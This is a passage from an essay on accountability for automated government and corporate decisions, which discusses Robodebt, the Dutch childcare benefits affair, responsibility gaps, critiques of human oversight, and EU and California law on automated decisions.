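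Many people questioned Robodebt, but those who could have stopped it had reasons not to listen. The Royal Commission described intense pressure to find savings and a culture in which officials feared delivering bad news. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of officials, concluded that when people sought assurances, too few checked whether anyone had acted on them.

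### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications for childcare benefits, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that one of the program's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the reviewers got no information about why an application had scored high.

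The score estimated the risk that an application contained mistakes, not the risk of fraud. But the authority treated many parents as fraudsters. It also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full amount. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

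The model caused only part of this harm. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency, and they did not need a score to do so. The repayments were severe because of the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

An official reviewing a file could have checked the parent's documents but not the reason the program had chosen her. Even a careful reviewer who found a real mistake in every file might never have noticed that the program was sending her a disproportionate number from parents without Dutch nationality. To see that, someone had to compare the scores of thousands of applicants. The Dutch data protection authority investigated and concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. (By contrast, one payslip was enough to expose Robodebt's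 error.)

Parents could not easily contest the decisions because the authority often didn't tell them what was wrong with their applications. When some of them later obtained their files, officials had blacked out many of the pages. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors disregarded the memo, much as the Australian officials had disregarded their lawyers' advice.

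### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People usually hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. The makers of a learning system don't set its behaviour in advance, and its operators often can't predict it, so there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

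Suppose a hospital's mammogram software starts missing one kind of tumour on images from a new X-ray machine. The developer had never seen such images, the hospital followed the instructions, and the radiologist had good reason to rely on a low score. A woman's cancer goes untreated although everyone seems to have behaved sensibly.

One reply is that people can foresee that a system will be unpredictable even if they can't foresee what it will do. The developer could have warned that it had tested the software only with certain machines, and the hospital could have tried it on a few hundred local images with known results. If they skipped these steps, they are at fault for skipping them. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because some failures would get past any reasonable test. In those cases, a hospital or an insurer can compensate the patient even if no one is at fault, as many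 countries do for people harmed by vaccines.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there is more than one responsibility gap. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to the person harmed, who must account for it to the public, or who has the duty to prevent the next failure. Compensation solves none of these problems. Nor does finding the fault always settle who is to blame, since a hospital could trace a failure to its software and still have no one to hold at fault.

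Robodebt fits what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980 better than it fits Matthias's gap. When dozens of people each contribute a little to a decision, each can point to someone else who had more knowledge or power. Matthias's gap is a poor fit because many officials understood averaging and knew of the legal doubts.

Sometimes the blame falls on a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where much of the blame fell on the operators even though a light on the control panel had misled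 them. They thought a valve was shut when it had stuck open, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

A radiologist could be in the same position if she had four minutes per patient, a score with no reasons, and sole legal responsibility for the result. Albright's judges, however, seemed to be protected by the program's recommendations. The same job can involve both blame and protection, because an organisation may excuse people who follow the machine and punish those who override it and turn out to be wrong. Someone who expects this has a reason to follow advice she thinks is mistaken. A hospital that wants radiologists to override scores they think are wrong would have to judge each override by what the radiologist knew at the time, and question her just as closely when she follows a bad score.

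### Human oversight and its critics

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias and partly because their overrides often make decisions worse. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, while the people who chose to buy the algorithm escape scrutiny.

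Robodebt supports him on the second point. In early 2017, when criticism was at its height, the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image without reconsidering averaging itself. The manual step did not make averaging any more accurate, and between 52% and 66% of the scheme's debts still involved it over the next three financial years.

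Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Without that evidence, the agency couldn't use the algorithm, even with a human in charge.

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this, since they also object to having a person merely sign off on the output. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system, including the people who run it, responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. The second is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

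Robodebt's manual step fails the first condition because a payslip that proved the average wrong counted only if the recipient found it and sent it in. The Allegheny screeners, who could draw on what they knew of each family, came much closer to meeting it. But most of the judges Angelova studied also had their own information, yet their overrides made the results worse. Green is therefore right to ask for evidence about each proposed arrangement. The case for human control is stronger where accuracy isn't the only aim. A defendant may want someone to hear him out and explain the sentence, even if a program would predict his behaviour slightly better.

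### How much a score may decide

Several laws make a person's rights depend on how heavily a decision relies on the machine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European regulators have advised that Article 22 still applies when human involvement is only a token step, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

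A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency would not reveal how it had weighted her data, and argued that it only produced scores while its customers made the decisions. The bank couldn't explain the score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person (*SCHUFA*, C-634/21). The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in her legal protection, which the ruling closes by placing duties on the company that has the information.

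In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose method was a trade secret. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS, and noted that he could check the answers that went into his score. But it said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies had questioned whether they treat minorities fairly. These warnings give a judge reasons for caution but don't help her work out how far to discount a particular score.

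Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone from 1 July 2027. If the employer relies on it primarily, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily". The reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as witness interviews, and this choice can determine whether an error is found. For example, if a warehouse's scanner failed for an hour and the system scored a worker as idle, a manager may discover the mistake by asking the worker's colleagues but will only confirm it by rereading the scanner data.

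The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. If she asks, the employer must describe her data. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Unlike that bill, the new law doesn't cover hiring or promotion (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

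"Solely", "strongly" and "primarily" all describe how much an output influenced a decision, which people can't reliably judge in hindsight. Records can help show that influence. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, it is drawing strongly on the score, regardless of its stated policy. An employer could also ask a manager to write down her view before she sees the system's output, as experimenters do when they measure reliance.

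Whether a law applies also depends on how it defines the technology. The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. California's law excludes calculators. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to even simple automated processing, so it is better suited to cases where a government harms people through basic arithmetic.

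### What the affected person can demand

In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what people can learn about an automated decision (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

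Lucie's bank could give her an explanation of that kind by telling her what her score would be without the late payments. The ruling requires the explanation to describe what the company actually did, so a plausible story isn't enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or court, which then decides what Lucie may see.

Esposito has a different worry, that explanations of algorithmic decisions may have to be too detailed and precise, leaving less room to contest the result. Lawyers and judges need some ambiguity to interpret a rule and dispute a decision. Lucie might spend her whole appeal arguing about the date of a payment and never ask whether a missed bill at 22 should count against her at all. But she can't ask that until she knows the bill counted, so Esposito's worry is a reason to let people dispute the rule as well as the data,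 and only a weak reason to tell them less.

The AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, employment and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't require the organisation to explain the model's internal workings.

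The EU's 2026 Omnibus law, which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

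### Dividing the work of interpretation

No single person can do all the checking a prediction needs. A radiologist can't measure her software's error rate from one patient, and the software's developer doesn't know that the patient has found a lump. It makes sense to give each task to whoever has the information for it. The table shows one way to divide the tasks and applies it to Robodebt.

| Who | What they should do | What happened in Robodebt |
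|---|---|---|
| Developer | State what the output measures and where it has been tested | Officials removed the word "averaging" from the proposal |
| Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Check accuracy on local cases and set the threshold for action | Human Services knew that averaged debts usually differed from manual ones, and went ahead |
| User | Add the facts of the case and record the reasons for the decision | The scheme removed most staff from the process, and one worker said they could not check results against evidence on file |
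| Affected person | Be able to see the basis of the decision and contest it | People had to disprove the debt themselves, and winning at the tribunal changed only their own case |

Dividing the duties between developer and deployer would have helped. If the developer had been required to write "this figure is correct only for people with a steady income", the cabinet committee would have had an obvious question to ask. If the deployer had been required to publish its comparison of averaged and manual debts, the scheme would have been hard to launch. In the Dutch case, the deployer's duty matters most, because only the tax authority could compare scores across all applicants.

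But Robodebt also shows a weakness in dividing the tasks. Human Services checked Robodebt's accuracy and then ignored what it found. Dividing the tasks can even worsen the problem of many hands, since each party can do its own part and assume that somebody else will act on the results. Someone also has to be responsible for the overall conclusion that a particular output justifies a particular action.

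*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) offers a way to tell whether anyone answers for a judgement. It covers scholarly interpretations written with the help of generative AI, but its conditions carry over well to predictions. It must be possible to identify who holds the judgement, that person or group must be able to state the reasons for it, and counterexamples must be able to change it. For this to have any effect in an institution, there must also be a way to withdraw the judgement, and someone must bear the consequences. The holder can be a team if outsiders can tell who in it is responsible for what.

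In Robodebt, the judgement was that an averaged income proves a debt. Human Services held that judgement, so the first condition was roughly met, although its officials hid it from the cabinet. Their stated reason was that an average was the best evidence available when someone didn't reply. This was a bad reason, because the best available evidence may still be too weak to prove anything. The scheme failed most clearly in how it handled counterexamples. Each time the tribunal rejected an averaged debt, the ruling was a counterexample to the whole method, but the department treated it as applying only to one person's account.

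An institution can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make it stop using a method. A welfare agency might commit to suspending a method after ten successful appeals on the same ground, and a hospital might withdraw a cut-off if the software misses more than a set number of cancers in a year. The hospital would have to choose that number carefully, because even good software will miss more cancers in some years by chance. It should take far fewer legal rulings that the method itself is invalid than occasional wrong predictions to make an institution stop.

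In line with this approach, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that tribunal cases raising significant legal issues go to senior officials. It also recommended that departments explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear path to review, and release the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Releasing the rule would have been enough to reveal the fault in Robodebt. To examine a neural network, experts would also need its error rates for different groups and permission to run tests on it.

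None of this works if senior officials receive the warning and keep quiet, as several did in Australia. The Commission therefore recommended a body to audit automated decisions and a law requiring department heads to help the Ombudsman's investigations. It also recommended allowing disciplinary findings against former department heads, because the people who approved a scheme may have left by the time it collapses.
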